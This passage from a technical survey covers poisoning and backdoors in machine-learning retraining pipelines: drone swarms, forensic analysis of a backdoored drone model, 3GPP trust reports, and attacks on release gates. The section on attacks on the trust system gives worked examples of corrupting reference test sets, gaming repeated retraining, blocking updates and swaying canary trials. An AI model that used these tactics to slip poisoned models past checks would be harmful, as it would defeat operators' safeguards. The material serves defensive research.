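Some pipelines cannot easily follow the order in the first table. For example, a drone that learns in flight cannot hold new data for a day or ask an expert to check a sample. Anisetti and colleagues propose a methodology that would let the organisations behind a drone swarm exchange data and train models together. They would use federated learning or incremental learning, in which a model learns from new data as they arrive. The methodology is meant to guarantee set requirements, including security, even when some participants might attack the data or the weights.

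In the post *New Paper Accepted*, Bena (2025), one of the paper's authors, describes the work as setting out a vision. The paper is therefore better evidence of what such a system should do than of how well one would work. The problem was still open in May 2026, when the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society (IEEE AESS, 2026) invited engineers to develop federated learning that withstands poisoned updates, for use in drones and avionics. Entries must cope with limited bandwidth and with data that differ between devices.

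Researchers have tested one part of recovery, crash investigation, more thoroughly. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for investigating whether in-flight learning caused a crash when nobody can retrieve the drone. In one of the paper's scenarios, a drone learns to follow enemy tanks that carry a certain mark. The enemy then removes the mark, and the drone loses its target and hovers in place, where it is easy to shoot down or capture.

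To investigate the crash, the ground station needs the model as it was at the time. Sending all the weights of an 11-million-parameter model at 32 bits each would take about an hour over the 0.1-megabit-per-second link in this scenario. The system therefore sends only the groups of neurons that contribute most to the model's answers. Sending 5% of the groups was enough to detect poisoning.

The system correctly identified the model as the cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%). A backdoored model caused all 48, so the result does not measure how often the system would attribute a mechanical failure to a healthy model. Huang and colleagues also assume that the radio link and the ground station are secure.

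### Mobile networks

Mobile networks use machine learning for tasks such as saving energy and balancing traffic. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for these networks, has considered how to ask for a trustworthy model and report the result. The details are in 3GPP's *pCR 28.908 Evaluation for AI/ML trustworthiness* (2023), a proposal from Nokia, Intel and NEC.

The three fields in each trust report give a type of trustworthiness (explainability, fairness or robustness), a metric and a score. An operator could request a certain score for the training data, and the service that trains the model would report the score it achieved.

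This would give different companies a common format, but it would do little against poisoning. The proposal gives the share of missing values as an example of a robustness metric for data, but a poisoned record can have every field filled in. The proposal also suggests that adding noise can keep data free of poisoning, although adding noise to a file's features would not correct a wrong label. It leaves each vendor to decide how to achieve trustworthiness.

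A more promising part of the proposal lets the operator supply test data. The report then lists which of these data the service used, so the operator could insist on a reference set that the trainer had never seen.

The proposal's evaluation checks only whether the new fields would fit into existing messages, and concludes that the design is feasible. ETSI's *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024), the published version of 3GPP's study, describes about 52 uses and recommends standardising only some of them first. The current specification, ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), lists more than 20 data types, none of them for trustworthiness.

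It does include several parts of a release gate. The testing service must be able to report how a model performs on test data. Before release, an operator can try the model in an emulated network. If models load automatically, the operator can set a minimum test score and the hours when they may load. A register of versions makes it possible to recall an earlier model.

These rules mainly protect a network from poor models. The listed test measures, such as accuracy and recall, would miss most backdoors, and the service that trained a model may also test it. A draft of a separate security study, 3GPP (2022), lists poisoning of the radio network's AI as a key issue, but its solutions section was still an empty template.

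### What has been tested

Most tests cover only part of a pipeline:

| Design | How far the tests went | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghian and colleagues | Full retraining cycle on 13 data streams | An adaptive attacker |
| *WAPP* | Trust filter and learned firewall rules, including poison designed to pass some checks | Retraining of model weights |
| Wu and colleagues' CURATOR | Working robot controllers that exchange lessons, including lessons with forged origins | Retraining of model weights |
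| Dolejš and colleagues | Poisoned malware detector, and a filter for its feed | Recall after retraining on the filtered feed |
| Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses | Recording and replay of training | Poison in the declared data |
| Huang and colleagues | Investigation of simulated drone crashes | Prevention, and crashes with other causes |
| Stokes and colleagues' VAMP | Written design | Any attack |
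| Anisetti and colleagues | Proposed methodology | Performance in a real swarm |
| 3GPP | Assessment on paper | Any attack |

*WAPP* and CURATOR come closest to testing a whole system under attack, but neither retrains a neural network. Of these designs, the one with the most complete retraining cycle has not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

### Attacks on the trust system

Once a pipeline relies on trust scores and tests, attackers have a reason to target them. In 3GPP's proposal, the service that trains the model also reports its score, so an intruder in that service could report a false score with a valid signature. The operator can reduce this risk by using a separate machine to calculate the score from signed evidence.

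A central server that scores participants' updates in federated learning can become a target itself, because an attacker who breaks into it can corrupt all the scores. *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) removes this central scorer and has participants judge one another's updates by how similar they are. But if hostile participants outnumber honest ones, this comparison may favour the hostile group.

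Corrupting the reference set can be even more effective. Suppose it has 10,000 records, and an attacker changes the labels of 100 that the old model classified correctly. The attacker also poisons the candidate model so that it predicts the false labels for those 100 records and makes 50 more mistakes than the old model on the rest. With the correct labels, the candidate would score 1.5 percentage points worse than the old model. On the corrupted set, it scores 0.5 points better, because the test counts its 100 wrong answers as correct and the old model's 100 correct answers as wrong.

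Signing the reference set and requiring two people to approve any change would make this harder. The operator should also retest the last trusted model after each change. In this example, its score would suddenly fall by one percentage point. Real drift could cause the same drop, so a person should look at the records responsible for it before accepting the new set.

Repeated retraining can let a harmful model through even a sound gate. The ETSI specification allows the testing service to start retraining when a model fails. If each harmful candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. The pipeline should therefore stop and alert a person after a few failures.

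An attacker may also want to prevent updates, for example to keep an old malware detector in service. In the feed of a million records a day, the filter normally flags about 10,000. If the pipeline stops retraining whenever the filter flags more than 2%, an attacker can block every update by adding about 10,200 obviously suspicious records a day, which are much easier to make than poison that passes the filter. Quarantining only the sources that sent the suspicious records would let updates continue with data from the other sources, unless the attacker can send records through those too.

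Staged releases have a similar weakness, since an attacker who supplies some of the traffic can block a better model. In Sadeghian and colleagues' canary release, the candidate passes only if it wins at least 55 of 100 records where exactly one model is right. Suppose it would win 60% of such records in honest traffic. If an attacker supplies ten of the 100 records and the old model wins all ten, the expected result is 54 to 46, which is too small a lead to pass. The attacker would have to know where the models disagree, but could learn this by querying both during the trial.

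Rollback can be dangerous if an attacker can choose the version, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature. The signed release record should therefore include a version number, and the server should refuse versions that the operator has withdrawn.

### How to test a whole pipeline

A test should start with the attacks that matter most for the system. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a way to choose them. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire, for one type of attacker, about the model, its security and the harm that different failures would cause. The software ranks attacks by how feasible they are, how often they succeeded in published experiments and how much damage they would do. The rankings agreed well with experts' judgement on six applications. That agreement doesn't show that the rankings predict real attacks, but an operator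 could use them to compare the risks from, say, an outside user and an employee who can write to the model registry.

The test should then run for many rounds, with an attacker who can change tactics after each one. The operator needs to state the attacker's limits, including how many accounts they control, how many records they can submit per round and what they can see. An attacker who can tell which records passed will learn much faster than one who sees only the released model.

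The stream also needs real drift. It helps to run the same pipeline four times: with neither drift nor an attack, with drift alone, with an attack alone, and with both. The run with drift alone shows how many useful updates the defences block; without it, a pipeline that rejected everything new would look perfectly secure.

Trust scores should come from evidence the pipeline would have in practice. Murphy and colleagues' weighting experiment and the main PaTAS security test both relied on knowing which data were corrupted, so they show only the best a method could do. A realistic test would also include honest sources with poor records and hostile sources with good ones.

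An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a rare group. Suppose 5,000 of a million daily records come from speakers of a rare dialect, and the filter wrongly rejects 30% of them. Those 1,500 records could be among the 9,999 clean records rejected in the earlier example. The filter's overall false-positive rate would still be 1%, even though the model would lose almost a third of its examples of the dialect.

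The results should also show how long the damage lasts. If a model makes a million predictions a day, an attack that lowers accuracy by ten percentage points for three days causes 300,000 extra errors. One that lowers it by two points for 60 days causes 1.2 million. Measuring detection and recovery separately is useful because an operator may find an attack quickly but need weeks to remove the poisoned data and retrain. Recovery is complete only when the model performs as well as one trained without the poisoned data, including on inputs that contain the trigger.

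The operator should test the pipeline repeatedly, with different random seeds and different attackers. If none of 20 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test with one check switched off at a time would show which checks stop attacks and which mainly reject honest data.
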